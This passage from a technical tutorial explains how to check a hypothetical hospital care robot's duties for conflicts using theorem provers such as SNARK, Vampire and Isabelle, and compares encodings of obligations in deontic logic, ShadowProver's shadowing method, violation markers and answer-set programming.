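COLT may refer to a patient by bed and GEN by name. The terms patient-in(bed4) and smith don't unify, so the prover will not connect COLT's duty towards the patient in bed 4 with GEN's report that Smith needs money. To make the connection, the pool must contain the equation patient-in(bed4) = smith, and the prover must have a rule for using it.

That rule is paramodulation, which replaces a term in a clause with an equal one. From the equation and NeedsMoney(smith) it derives NeedsMoney(patient-in(bed4)). Equations work in both directions, so without guidance the prover will try both and do much of the work twice. An ordering on terms fixes one direction, for example always replacing the bed with the name. (The replacement is only valid for plain facts. As the founder of the hospital showed earlier, it goes wrong inside beliefs.)

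### The check in SNARK

Here is the care robot's pool in the syntax that Stickel and colleagues document. The set of support contains the two duties but not the facts.

```lisp
(initialize)
(use-resolution t)
(assert-supported nil)

(assert 'needs-money :name 'gen-needs-money)
(assert '(not other-legal-activity) :name 'gen-no-legal-work)
(assert '(implies (and take-care needs-money) give-money)
        :name 'care-means-money)
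(assert '(implies give-money have-money) :name 'must-have-to-give)
(assert '(implies have-money (or sell-drug other-legal-activity))
        :name 'money-sources)
(assert '(implies sell-drug illegal-act) :name 'drug-law)

(assert 'take-care :name 'colt-duty :supported t)
(assert '(not illegal-act) :name 'prohibition :supported t)

(closure)
```

The last line makes SNARK derive consequences until it finds a contradiction or has none left to derive. To check whether a particular conclusion follows, the user would write `(prove 'illegal-act)` instead and leave out the prohibition, since SNARK adds ¬illegal-act itself.

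SNARK prints each formula as a "row" with its name or number and its origin. In that format, the proof would start and end like this:

```lisp
(Row colt-duty
  take-care
  assertion)
(Row care-means-money
  (or (not take-care) (not needs-money) give-money)
  assertion)
(Row 9
  (or (not needs-money) give-money)
  (resolve colt-duty care-means-money))
...
(Row 15
  false
  (resolve 14 prohibition))
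```

A real run may number the rows differently and print fewer of them, because SNARK can merge a resolution step with the rewriting that follows it. The names are optional and do not affect the search, but they let an engineer see at a glance that a proof used COLT's duty and GEN's report.

SNARK returns `:PROOF-FOUND` if it derives *false* and `:AGENDA-EMPTY` if it runs out of inferences. Most users of a theorem prover respond to an empty agenda by looking for mistakes, but to someone checking a robot it looks like good news, so mistakes in the input can easily go unnoticed. Resolution is off by default, and without the second line of the file SNARK might be unable to connect the premises. Writing "need-money" in one place and "needs-money" in another would also break the chain of inference. A sensible precaution is to add a known conflict to the pool and confirm that the prover finds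 it.

#### Sorts

Sorts are categories such as "robot" and "patient". If the user declares that Cares takes a robot and then a patient, SNARK rejects a sentence that reverses them. Sorts also shorten the search, because SNARK does not try to unify a robot with a patient. Sorts do not catch misspelled names, since SNARK accepts undeclared symbols.

SNARK cannot deduce that something belongs to a sort, so its sort must be known in advance. "Patient" is therefore a good candidate for a sort, but "illegal act" is not, because the check has to determine whether an act is illegal.

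#### Outside data and arithmetic

SNARK lets the user attach a Lisp procedure to a symbol, so that a statement such as Controlled(morphine) triggers a lookup in a table or an external database. This avoids copying a national drug register into the knowledge base by hand. The prover uses the result like any other fact, so the check is only as reliable as the procedure and the register.

Attached procedures also do arithmetic. For example, SNARK replaces (+ 2 2) directly with 4. This kind of rewriting can compute a total from known numbers, but it cannot search for an unknown number that satisfies several limits.

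#### Time

SNARK has a built-in reasoner for moments and intervals, with thirteen basic relations between two intervals, such as "before", "meets" and "during". Suppose quiet hours begin the moment therapy ends, and the robot's music session falls within quiet hours. SNARK can infer, without any rules from the user, that therapy comes before the music.

The user still has to specify how each duty behaves over time. Stickel and colleagues point out that someone who owns something for a whole period owns it during every part of that period, while a company that is profitable over a period may not be profitable in every part of it. Duties differ in the same way. A robot that must monitor a patient all night must also do so between two and three o'clock, but a robot that must make three rounds tonight need not make all three in that hour. According to the notes distributed with Stickel's program,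 the manual has not kept up with changes, especially in temporal and spatial reasoning, so this part of it needs some caution.

#### Answers and limits

In a hospital with forty robots, the user needs to know which robot and which act caused a contradiction, not just that one exists. If the user adds an answer term to a query, SNARK reports the values that made the proof work. For example, `(prove '(and (does ?r ?a) (illegal ?a)) :answer '(ans ?r ?a))` searches for a robot and an illegal act it would do. The user can then call `(closure)` to search for another proof, which may give another answer.

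Invented function names can make these answers awkward. For the rule about paid activities, the answer might be source(robot7, smith), which identifies the robot and the patient but describes the act only as whatever paid for the gift. SNARK can exclude chosen symbols from answers. It can also give conditional answers, such as "this pair if a certain fact holds, otherwise that pair", when the premises don't determine which case applies.

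Stickel and colleagues describe stopping a long search by pressing a key, after which the user can abandon the run or resume it later. A robot has nobody at the keyboard, so the program that calls SNARK has to enforce a time limit. The statistics at the end of a run are also worth checking, since they include the number of formulas SNARK deleted because the agenda was full. If that number is above zero, one of the deleted formulas might have led to a proof, so an empty agenda no longer shows that the pool is consistent.

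### Which prover to use

Stickel's SNARK is a reasonable choice for a group that works in Lisp or already has software built on it, as the Rensselaer laboratory does with ShadowProver. It is harder to recommend for a new project because its reasoning code dates from 2012, although the repository last changed in February 2025.

Other provers have improved a great deal since then, and an annual competition measures their performance. TPTP, the project whose problem library the competition uses, published these results for 2025. A dash means the prover did not run in that division.

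| Problems solved in 2025 | Vampire 5.0 | E 3.3.0 | iProver 3.9.3 | cvc5 1.3.0 | Prover9 1109a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order theorems (500) | 455 | 364 | 367 | 290 | 119 |
| Clauses without function symbols (200) | 186 | 88 | 168 | – | – |
| Theorems with arithmetic (150) | 131 | – | 74 | 108 | – |
| Non-theorems, typed first-order (150) | 110 | – | 86 | 56 | – |
| Sledgehammer problems (1000) | 434 | 429 | – | 294 | – |

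Vampire was the first system to win all eight divisions of the world championship for theorem provers, according to CIIRC CTU's *The Vampire theorem prover dominates all eight categories at the world championship* (2025). It won every division again in Lisbon on 27 July 2026, according to TU Wien Informatics's *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (2026). Both institutions help develop Vampire, but the published 2025 scores leave little doubt that it is a strong prover.

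SNARK did not compete in either year, so it has no recent score. The closest stand-in is probably Prover9 1109a, an old version that the organisers enter every year as a fixed benchmark. Prover9 is the successor to Otter, the prover whose style SNARK follows. Prover9 1109a solved about a quarter as many first-order theorems as Vampire. This is only a rough guide, since SNARK's special reasoners and a user's tuning could make a large difference on a particular knowledge base.

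These scores are also a very poor guide to how provers perform on small pools. Sutcliffe (2026), in *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)*, explains that the organisers leave out purely propositional problems, and normally also those that most provers can solve. The care robot's eight sentences would not qualify for the competition. Every prover in the table's first row should handle them easily, so a builder with a few dozen simple rules can choose whichever prover is most convenient.

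For a large pool of first-order rules, Vampire is the obvious prover to start with, and E is worth running beside it. The two performed almost equally well on the Sledgehammer problems, which come from people's work in a proof assistant, and E solved 36 that no other entrant solved. If the pool names a finite set of robots, patients and drugs and has no function symbols, iProver is also a strong option, while E is rather weak. Using "there is" inside a general rule introduces function symbols, so a builder who can avoid it has easier problems to solve.

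The old search controls are still in use. In a log from the Lisbon competition (TPTP, 2026), Vampire runs a schedule of strategies, one of which turns on the set of support. A modern prover tries many combinations of settings, so the user has less need to guess the right one.

A proof search alone is a poor way to confirm that a pool is consistent, because it succeeds only if the pool contains a contradiction. Prover9 comes with Mace4, which looks for a finite model instead. An engineer can start both on the same pool and wait for either to finish. If someone removes COLT from the care robot, Mace4 should be able to return a situation in which the robot gives no money and breaks no rule. New versions of both programs entered the 2026 competition, so they are no longer abandoned, though the 2025 benchmark entry might suggest otherwise. Vampire and iProver can also establish consistency, as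 the non-theorem scores show.

Problems involving numbers need a different kind of tool, an SMT solver such as cvc5, which combines logic with procedures for arithmetic. Suppose Smith needs 400 dollars by Friday, and the robot can legally earn 12 dollars an hour and has 30 free hours. The solver can immediately determine that no number of hours h satisfies both 12h ≥ 400 and h ≤ 30. If the robot had 40 free hours, the solver could return a value of h that works.

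SMT solvers are usually recommended for arithmetic, and they are most dependable when a problem involves specific quantities and no "for every". A robot's limits on doses, battery charge and working hours usually take this form. In the competition, Vampire solved more of the arithmetic problems than the SMT solver cvc5 (131 against 108), but those problems are theorems chosen to be hard for provers. TPTP's *The CADE ATP System Competition* (2025) lists cvc5 as an unranked demonstration entry. The competition dropped its arithmetic division in 2026, so it offers no newer comparison.

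All these tools work best once the duties have become plain sentences. Isabelle, a proof assistant, is better for keeping "obligatory" or "believes" as operators in the logic. It uses higher-order logic, which can quantify over properties as well as things and is expressive enough to define a deontic logic inside it. Its Sledgehammer tool can then pass individual questions to provers such as E and Vampire. Isabelle requires more work from a human expert, who has to define the logic and often has to guide the proof.

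## Writing obligations in logic

Under the compliance assumption, the prover finds a contradiction as soon as the robot has broken a duty, even if the rules are sensible. A good encoding should expose the conflict in the care robot's pool but stay consistent when an agent has merely failed to do its duty.

### Duties as plain facts

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle that has troubled deontic logicians ever since. Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in the s(CASP) Goal-directed Predicate Answer Set Programming*, discuss a version about a man called Jones:

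| Sentence | As a plain fact | In SDL |
|---|---|---|
| Jones ought to go and help his neighbours | go | Ob(go) |
| It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming | go → tell | Ob(go → tell) |
| If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them | ¬go → ¬tell | ¬go → Ob(¬tell) |
| He doesn't go | ¬go | ¬go |

In ordinary English the four sentences are compatible. Jones has let his neighbours down, and he should at least not announce a visit that won't happen. If the sentences are written as plain facts, however, "go" and "¬go" contradict each other in a single resolution step. Anything follows from a contradiction (the principle of explosion), so a prover can then show both that Jones should tell his neighbours and that he shouldn't.

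Writing obligations as plain facts still works well until somebody acts. It exposes the care robot's conflict, and any prover accepts the input. But the third sentence is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only once another duty has been broken. A robot that has missed Smith's evening visit needs such rules to decide what to do next, and this way of writing obligations makes them useless at that moment.

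SDL separates "Jones ought to go" from "Jones goes", so the first and last sentences no longer clash. The set is still contradictory:

1. SDL has the axiom Ob(p → q) → (Ob(p) → Ob(q)). Applied to the second sentence, it gives Ob(go) → Ob(tell).
2. Jones ought to go, so Ob(tell) follows.
3. Jones doesn't go, so the third sentence gives Ob(¬tell).
4. SDL's no-conflict axiom rules out having both Ob(tell) and Ob(¬tell).

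Some logicians have tried to avoid this problem by giving each duty its own time, since Jones should tell his neighbours before he sets off. Gupta and colleagues repeat an example by Prakken and Sergot in which this doesn't help, because everything in it concerns the same moment. There ought to be no dogs, but there are dogs. If there are no dogs, there ought to be no warning sign, and if there are dogs, there ought to be a sign.

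Another option is to rewrite the conditional duties. Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, compare three versions of a similar puzzle about theft, where s means "he steals" and p means "he is punished":

| Sentence | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| He ought not to steal | Ob(¬s) | Ob(¬s) | Ob(¬s) |
| He steals | s | s | s |
| If he steals, he ought to be punished | s → Ob(p) | Ob(s → p) | s → Ob(p) |
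| If he doesn't, he ought not to be punished | Ob(¬s → ¬p) | Ob(¬s → ¬p) | ¬s → Ob(¬p) |
| Result | Contradictory | Consistent | Consistent |

Version 2 is consistent but useless. The rule about punishing thieves already follows from the ban on stealing, because no ideal world contains a theft. Worse, the ban and the last rule together imply Ob(¬p), so the thief ought to go unpunished.

Furbach and colleagues prefer version 3, which correctly implies that the thief ought to be punished. Its last rule is redundant but harmless once he has stolen. The same pattern works less well for Jones, because his second sentence becomes go → Ob(tell). We can then derive that he ought to tell his neighbours only once he goes, which is too late to warn them.

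### Ideal worlds in first-order logic

SNARK has no built-in operator for "obligatory", but it can treat worlds as ordinary objects. Every statement gets a world as an extra argument, so needs-money becomes NeedsMoney(w). The relation R(w, v) means that v is an ideal alternative to w. The translation of "p is obligatory at w" is then:

∀v (R(w, v) → P(v))

SDL also needs the seriality axiom, which guarantees at least one ideal alternative to every world:

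∀w ∃v R(w, v)

Standard deontic logic (SDL) requires every world to have at least one ideal alternative. Otherwise, two conflicting duties could both hold simply because there were no ideal worlds to check. Furbach and Schon (2014), in *Deontic Logic for Human Reasoning*, note that translations of SDL can stay within decidable fragments of first-order logic, for which a suitable program always reaches an answer.

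Now take the repaired care-robot pool, with a as the actual world. COLT's duty and the designers' prohibition apply to the ideal alternatives to a. The natural way to write everything else is as a description of a itself, and the prover then misses the conflict. This model satisfies every premise:

| | Actual world | Ideal world |
|---|---|---|
| take-care | false | true |
| needs-money | true | false |
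| give-money | false | false |
| have-money | false | false |
| sell-drug | false | false |
| other-legal-activity | false | false |
| illegal-act | false | false |

In the ideal world, the robot takes care of a patient who isn't poor. The premises don't rule this out, because GEN's report that the patient needs money applies only to the actual world.

The robot's four general rules and GEN's two facts must all hold in every world. Extending only the rules isn't enough, because they already hold in both of the table's worlds. With the facts extended too, seriality guarantees an ideal world in which the robot takes care of a patient who needs money and has no legal way to earn it. The seven-step proof from the previous section applies in that world and reaches the same contradiction.

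If all facts are global, this test gives the same result as the compliance assumption. Its advantage comes from leaving some facts local, so that a robot that neglects its patient in the actual world can still have a duty to care for him.

The drawback is an odd reading of the facts. If Smith needs money in every ideal alternative, SDL makes it obligatory that he needs money. A prover would then derive that no one may relieve his poverty.

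Someone also has to decide which facts to make global. If Jones's failure to go held in every world, it would contradict his duty to go. A sensible rule is to make a fact global only if the agent cannot change it. Smith probably cannot change his poverty tonight, but "the robot does no other legal activity" is ambiguous. This fact belongs in every world if no legal work exists, but if the robot merely hasn't looked for any, the ideal world may be one where it does, and the conflict is not real.

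#### Two surgery robots

Furbach and colleagues used worlds in this way to recheck the two hospital robots from the 2006 demonstration by Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello. The four candidate codes are:

- J obliges the first robot to end a patient's life support.
- J* adds to J a duty on the second robot to delay the pain medication.
- O forbids the second robot to delay the medication.
- O* adds to O a ban on ending life support.

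Four more rules assign a grade to each combination of actions. The best grade goes to leaving life support on and delivering the medication promptly. Like GEN's facts, these rules would have no effect if they held only in the actual world, so Furbach and colleagues extended them to the ideal worlds.

For each code, they added the claim that some ideal world lacks the best grade, then used Hyper to look for a contradiction. Hyper is a first-order prover that also decides description logics, a family of logics for defining concepts and their relations. Only O* produced a contradiction, so only O* guarantees the best outcome. The proof covers only ideal worlds, where both robots comply, although they write that the outcome "will come to pass".

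They compared Hyper with Pellet, a reasoner built for description logics:

| Time in seconds | Pellet | Hyper, proof only | Hyper, with translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery robots | 2.548 | 0.048 | 2.596 |
| Surgery robots, grading rules global by default | 2.468 | 0.048 | 2.102 |
| Theft, version 1 | 2.31 | 0.03 | 1.749 |

Hyper spent nearly all of its time translating the input. The examples are so small that the table shows little about how Hyper would perform on a full hospital code. Still, Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015) point out in *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* that applications already using Hyper can add deontic checks without a new reasoning engine.

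#### LogiKEy

An engineer who isn't sure which deontic logic to use can define several inside one prover. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, present a framework for this called LogiKEy. It treats a sentence as a function that takes a world and returns true or false. In higher-order logic, SDL's operator then needs only one line:

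Ob = λφ. λw. ∀v. (R w v → φ v)

The symbol λ introduces a function's input, so Ob takes a sentence φ and a world w and checks whether φ holds in every ideal alternative to w. Once the user assumes seriality, Isabelle can prove the no-conflict axiom. To switch to another logic, the user changes the definitions and reruns the same examples.

LogiKEy also makes the choice between local and global facts explicit. The user can state a premise for one named actual world or for all worlds. If GEN's facts were local, Isabelle's model finder Nitpick should be able to return the two-world model above, which would show the engineer what went wrong.

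Higher-order logic is undecidable in general, so a search may never end. Benzmüller and colleagues reply that decidable problems in a modal logic such as SDL translate into decidable fragments of higher-order logic, and that their tools pass these fragments to specialised solvers. Citing case studies, several of them their own, they report that undecidability is often not a problem in practice.

### Belief and duty as ordinary predicates

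Translation into worlds takes some work. An engineer can skip it by writing "the robot believes that the patient in bed 4 is poor" as Believes(robot, poor(patient-in(bed4))), where "poor" is a function that builds a description. SNARK accepts this directly, and rules can quantify over beliefs like anything else.

The trouble starts with equality. In the earlier example, the robot doesn't know that this patient is the hospital's founder:

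1. Believes(robot, poor(patient-in(bed4)))
2. ¬Believes(robot, poor(founder))
3. patient-in(bed4) = founder

All three statements are true of an ignorant robot, but paramodulation turns the first into Believes(robot, poor(founder)), which contradicts the second. This is worse than a false alarm because the prover can derive any statement from a contradiction (the principle of explosion).

World arguments prevent this mistake. The equation holds in the actual world, but a different patient occupies bed 4 in some world compatible with the robot's beliefs, so the substitution isn't valid there.

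Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, say that writing obligations as ordinary predicates is the fastest approach but a flawed one. They also consider writing all of a modal logic's proof rules as first-order axioms, so that the theorem prover SNARK reasons about proofs. This second approach is accurate but can be very slow.

### Shadowing

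ShadowProver, a program by Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, instead gives the first-order prover a fresh atom, a statement with no internal structure, in place of each modal formula. They call this *shadowing*. In the founder example, "the robot believes the patient in bed 4 is poor" might become A₁ and "the robot believes the founder is poor" A₂. SNARK can no longer substitute anything inside either belief, so the false contradiction disappears.

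Atoms alone would also block valid reasoning about beliefs. ShadowProver therefore alternates between SNARK and a separate set of modal rules:

1. Shadow the premises and the question, and pass them to SNARK.
2. If SNARK finds a proof, return it.
3. Otherwise, apply the modal rules to the original formulas, and reason forward inside each modal context.
4. If this adds nothing new, report failure. If it adds something, go back to step 1.

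A small logic used to explain the method has operators for belief (B), obligation (O) and goals (G). One of its rules performs resolution inside an agent's beliefs. Another gives the agent a goal if the agent believes that it has a conditional duty and that the condition holds.

Suppose the care robot r has these premises at time t:

- B(r, t, PoorPatient(smith))
- B(r, t, ∀x (PoorPatient(x) → Needs(x, money)))
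- B(r, t, O(r, t, Needs(smith, money), Gives(r, smith)))
- G(r, t, Gives(r, smith)) → Alert(r)

The third means that the robot believes it ought to give Smith money if he needs it. The last is a safety rule that alerts staff whenever the robot adopts that goal. The question is whether Alert(r) follows.

| Round | What SNARK receives | SNARK's result | What the modal rules add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A₁, A₂, A₃, A₄ → Alert(r) | No proof | B(r, t, Needs(smith, money)) |
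| 2 | The same, plus A₅ | No proof | G(r, t, Gives(r, smith)) |
| 3 | The same, plus A₄ | Alert(r) | |

The last round works because the same formula always gets the same atom. The robot's new goal becomes A₄, which already stood for the first half of the safety rule. To search for a contradiction without naming a conclusion, the user would ask the prover to derive *false* instead of Alert(r).

Govindarajulu and colleagues present this as a sketch and leave the proofs of soundness and completeness to future work. Soundness would mean that every conclusion really follows, and completeness that the program can find every conclusion that does. This is more than a formality. Take two compatible sentences:

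- There is somebody whom the robot believes to be poor: ∃x B(r, t, Poor(x))
- There is somebody whom it does not believe to be poor: ∃x ¬B(r, t, Poor(x))

If the program replaces B(r, t, Poor(x)) with one atom A in both sentences, they become A and ¬A, a false contradiction. Replacing each whole sentence with its own atom avoids this, but SNARK can then do nothing with either sentence. The published sketch doesn't show how to handle such cases, though the actual program may handle them separately.

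SNARK may search forever in the first round, which would prevent the modal rules from ever running. Each call to SNARK therefore needs its own time limit.

#### The deontic cognitive event calculus

ShadowProver was designed for DCEC, whose obligations are much more detailed than SDL's. In DCEC, O(a, t, φ, ψ) means that agent a has a duty at time t to bring about ψ if φ holds, where ψ describes one of a's own actions. DCEC includes the condition partly to block puzzles like Chisholm's. *Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems* (2017) describes a planner that accepts any DCEC formula as a goal, including one about what Jack believes Jill believes.

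The extra detail makes it possible to describe an agent that acts against its own judgement, which philosophers call akrasia. Bringsjord and Giancola define akrasia with eight conditions, which the care robot could meet as follows. The robot believes that it ought to sit with Smith at two o'clock, but it wants to recharge then, and it knows that it can't do both. Its desire overrides its belief, and it recharges because of that desire. Later it believes that it should have stayed with Smith. Bringsjord and Giancola admit that "overriding" is purely mechanical here and leaves out the emotional struggle that people feel.

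One might expect DCEC to describe such a robot without contradiction, since believing in a duty is different from fulfilling it. But the printed rules allow this chain of inferences:

1. If an agent has a duty, believes that it has the duty and believes that the condition holds, it knows that it intends the required act.
2. If it intends the act, it perceives the act happening.
3. If it perceives something, it knows it.
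4. If it knows something, that thing is true.

So the act happens, which means these rules build in the compliance assumption for duties that are real and recognised. A robot that recharges instead of sitting with Smith then makes the description contradictory. The akratic description can stay consistent only if the duty is mistaken or the robot doesn't believe its condition holds. The second rule also places the act at the moment of intending, even when the agent intends it for later. A robot that decides at nine to make a midnight round would already be making it at nine, so this is probably an error in the rule. The small logic above is safer because a recognised duty yields only a goal there.

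Under another rule, an agent that believes both φ and φ → ψ also believes ψ. A second version of the rule doesn't require the agent to believe φ → ψ. If it is enough for φ → ψ to be true, the founder problem returns. The patient in bed 4 is the founder, so "if the patient in bed 4 is poor, the founder is poor" is true. When the robot believes that the patient in bed 4 is poor, the rule again wrongly implies that it believes the founder is poor.

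Misplaced negations are another danger. In their work on double effect, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord require that an action not be forbidden, and write this as:

Γ ⊬ ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t))

Here Γ is the agent's background knowledge, σ is the situation, and ⊬ means "does not prove". Read literally, the formula requires that the knowledge base not prove that the agent is free to act. This test rejects actions the knowledge base expressly permits and accepts actions the knowledge base consistently forbids. Deleting the first ¬ fixes the formula.

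### Conditional obligations

Building the condition into the obligation operator, instead of adding a separate "if", avoids Chisholm's puzzle. Dyadic deontic logics do this by writing O(ψ/φ) for "ψ is obligatory, given φ". Benzmüller and colleagues work through one such logic, Åqvist's system E, which ranks possible worlds from better to worse. In this system, O(ψ/φ) is true when ψ holds in every world that ranks best among those where φ holds.

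Jones's duties become O(go), O(tell/go) and O(¬tell/¬go), and this ranking satisfies them:

| Rank | Jones's conduct |
|---|---|
| Best | He goes and tells |
| Second | He stays at home and says nothing |
| Worst | He goes unannounced, or announces a visit and stays at home |

In the best world overall, he goes. In the best world where he goes, he says he is coming, and in the best world where he doesn't go, he says nothing. The actual world can be any world where he stays at home, so the four sentences are consistent, and none is redundant.

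System E is also too weak for finding conflicts. It places no conditions on the ranking, so there may be no best world. Suppose there are only two worlds and neither is at least as good as the other. Then there are no best worlds, so every statement is trivially true in all of them, and both p and ¬p are obligatory without contradiction. The care robot's conflict could go undetected in the same way. An engineer who wants to detect such conflicts must add the assumption that every condition that can hold has at least one best world, much as SDL needs seriality.

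System E also keeps SDL's odd result that whatever is settled is obligatory. A dyadic logic by Carmo and Jones avoids this. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) defines that logic so that something is an actual obligation only if it is false in at least one world still open to the agent. So Smith's poverty can't be an obligation if the robot can do nothing to change it.

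The same logic also has "ideal" obligations, which depend on a wider set of worlds than those still open to the agent. Once Jones can no longer reach his neighbours, going to them is no longer an actual obligation but can remain an ideal one. Ideal obligations suit the gambler from the section on choosing premises, who can't pay his debt tonight but still owes it.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe the logic's conditional obligations as defeasible and paraconsistent, meaning that they allow exceptions and some conflicts. This is useful for a robot that has to keep reasoning despite conflicts, but it means that a result of "consistent" doesn't show that the robot can fulfil all its duties.

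These logics can also expose faults in an ethical theory before anyone builds it into a robot. In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) added Kant's rule of universal law to Carmo and Jones's logic in about 100 lines of Isabelle. The rule prohibits acting on a principle that would defeat its own purpose if everybody followed it. Singh found that the rule was inconsistent when applied to principles whose circumstances already include the act and the goal, such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". After she excluded these principles, Nitpick found a model, which showed that the new rule was consistent with the logic.

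### Violation markers

A much simpler method works in plain first-order logic. The engineer gives each duty a marker that means "this duty has been broken" and writes the duty as "either it is fulfilled or its marker is true". Jones's sentences become:

- go ∨ v₁
- ¬go ∨ tell ∨ v₂
- go ∨ ¬tell ∨ v₃
- ¬go

The prover derives v₁, which means that Jones has broken his duty to go, and the set stays consistent. The prover can also help Jones decide whether to tell. Adding "tell" yields a second violation, v₃, while adding "¬tell" yields no new violation, so he should not tell.

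For the care robot, the duties become take-care ∨ v₁ and ¬illegal-act ∨ v₂. Together with the facts, they entail v₁ ∨ v₂, so the robot must break at least one duty. In general, the facts and marked duties entail that at least one marker is true exactly when assuming compliance would produce a contradiction. The engineer therefore gets the same information without explosion. Setting every marker to true satisfies all the duties, so any contradiction in the marked set must come from the facts.

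In a larger hospital, markers can take arguments. Broken(care, robot7, smith) identifies the duty, the robot and the patient, and SNARK can return these as an answer.

Markers do not provide a logic of obligation. They can't express a robot's beliefs about its duties or derive new duties from old ones. They also don't rank violations unless someone adds priorities. But they are probably the best place to start for a robot whose duties are already written as plain rules.

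### Obligations as constraints

Gupta and colleagues use answer-set programming, in which a program describes a problem and a solver returns all acceptable sets of conclusions, called answer sets. The language has two negations. "-go" means that the solver can prove that Jones does not go, while "not go" means only that it cannot prove that he goes. A rule with nothing before the ":-" is a constraint, and the solver discards any answer set that satisfies the rest of the rule.

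In their encoding, obligations are constraints. They can reject a situation but never prove that anything happens, which is a good fit for duties. For a duty that can be broken, the constraint switches itself off when there is an excuse. Jones's duties can take this form:

```prolog
excused :- not go, not excused.  % go, unless excused
excused :- -go.                  % staying away is an excuse
:- go, not tell.                 % if he goes, he must tell
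:- -go, not -tell.               % if not, he must not tell
```

The first line works as a constraint because it derives "excused" from the absence of any proof of "excused". This is a contradiction, so Jones must go unless another rule supplies the excuse. If the program leaves Jones's actions open, the solver returns two answer sets, one in which he goes and tells and one in which he stays at home and does not tell.

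This removes the paradox, but the second line shows that breaking the duty is enough to excuse the breach. An agent that picks any acceptable answer set therefore has no reason to go. Gupta and colleagues criticize a rival encoding for turning obligations into "mere suggestions", and the same criticism applies here if the agent chooses its own actions this way. The encoding is safer when "-go" is added only to record something that has already happened.

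It can also hide the conflicts an engineer is looking for. In a dilemma from Sartre, a man ought to join the French resistance and also ought to stay with his aged mother. Gupta and colleagues let each duty excuse him from the other, so the solver returns one answer set for joining and one for staying, and reports no conflict. For the care robot, the solver would likewise return one acceptable answer set in which the robot neglects its patient and another in which it sells drugs.

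To find the conflict, the engineer should first write both duties as constraints without excuses. If the solver then returns no answer set, the robot cannot fulfil both. The program must also leave the robot free to take care of the patient. Otherwise the solver may raise a false alarm, rejecting every answer set only because no rule proves take-care.

The system's explanations are an advantage. In a longer example, a man must return a borrowed car by noon, but he falls ill at eight and returns it at two. The solver reports that he missed the deadline and traces the excuse to his illness.

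Cabalar, Ciabattoni and van der Torre, who propose the rival encoding, give an example in which a cottage must have no fence, any fence must be white, and a cottage by the sea must have a fence. If a cottage already has a fence, their program lists the fence as both forbidden and obligatory. Gupta and colleagues object to such output and let the seaside rule override the ban. That may be what the rule's author meant, but the three sentences alone aren't enough to tell. For someone checking a robot's rules, it is more useful to see both duties and ask the author which should take priority.

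## Writing down what the agent knows and the rules it is under

A hospital's manual may well include a rule against breaking the law, but it won't include the fact that a robot can only give away money it has. The prover needs both as input, along with many other facts that human readers assume without noticing.

The care robot's four general rules are facts of this kind. If any one of them is missing, the other seven sentences are consistent and the prover finds no conflict. For each missing rule, the table gives a situation in which the other seven sentences are all true.

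| Missing rule | Situation that satisfies the other seven sentences |
|---|---|
| (take-care ∧ needs-money) → give-money | The robot takes care of Smith and gives him no money |
| give-money → have-money | The robot gives Smith money while it has none |
| have-money → (sell-drug ∨ other-legal-activity) | The robot has money that came from nowhere |
| sell-drug → illegal-act | The robot sells drugs and breaks no law |

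The last three situations are absurd, but the prover cannot detect this. The first is sensible, because a robot could take care of a poor patient by calling a social worker. Whoever wrote that rule decided that care means giving money, and the alarm about drugs depends on this decision.

### Links, names and closed lists

The rule that selling drugs is illegal links the terms for the robot's actions to the terms in its prohibitions. A real hospital would need many such links, because it buys modules from different companies. One module might record "hand over package 12", the pharmacy's list might contain "morphine", and the law might forbid "supplying a controlled drug". Without sentences that link these terms, the prover treats them as unrelated.

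Two modules that are each consistent and have no terms in common cannot contradict each other, even if a human reader sees a conflict. The exception is sentences that limit how many things exist. Before trusting a pooled check, an engineer should list the terms that each module shares with the rest of the pool, because a module that shares none will pass as long as it doesn't contradict itself.

The engineer also has to state that different names refer to different people. Suppose the hospital has a hardship fund that can pay one patient a night, and Smith and Jones both need money. The robot can legally help only one of them, so its duties conflict. But first-order logic allows two names for the same thing, so the sentences can all be true if Smith and Jones are one person. To find the conflict, the prover also needs smith ≠ jones. A ward with 40 patients needs 780 of these inequalities,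 one for each pair, so many provers accept a shorthand that declares a whole list of names distinct. The engineer must leave descriptions such as "the patient in bed 4" off that list, since they may well refer to someone already on it.

A list of options is open unless a sentence rules out any others. The rule in the table does this by reasoning from the robot's money back to its source: if the robot has money, it got the money by selling drugs or by other legal activity. The more natural rule, "selling drugs brings in money" (sell-drug → have-money), is true but useless here, because it leaves open where the robot's money came from.

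Closed lists must be kept up to date. If the hospital creates its hardship fund next month and nobody adds it to the list, the prover will keep reporting a conflict that the robot could resolve by filling in a form.

### Time and the effects of actions

None of the eight sentences mentions a time. The robot may have no money at six o'clock and some at ten, but without the times, "has money" and "doesn't have money" contradict each other.

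Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give a version of COLT's duty with times in it, written in DCEC:

∀t Ob(I*, t, ⊤, happens(action(I*, take-care-of-needs(patient)), t))

The robot refers to itself as I*, and ⊤ is a condition that is always true. Read literally, the formula requires an act of care at every moment, so a robot that stops to recharge violates it. A duty to give Smith money at ten tonight is easier to fulfil, but the prover needs a description of what actions change to check it.

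The event calculus, the first-order theory inside DCEC, describes change with a few predicates:

- happens(e, t): event e happens at time t.
- holds(f, t): state f holds at time t.
- initiates(e, f, t): if e happens at t, f holds afterwards.
- terminates(e, f, t): if e happens at t, f no longer holds afterwards.

Selling drugs then looks like this, for any robot r:

initiates(action(r, sell-drugs), has-money(r), t)
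terminates(action(r, sell-drugs), has-drugs(r), t)

These lines leave out everything that the sale does not change, such as Smith's illness and the robot's location. Listing all of that for every action would take far too long, a difficulty known as the frame problem. The event calculus handles it with general axioms. One of them makes a state last until something ends it:

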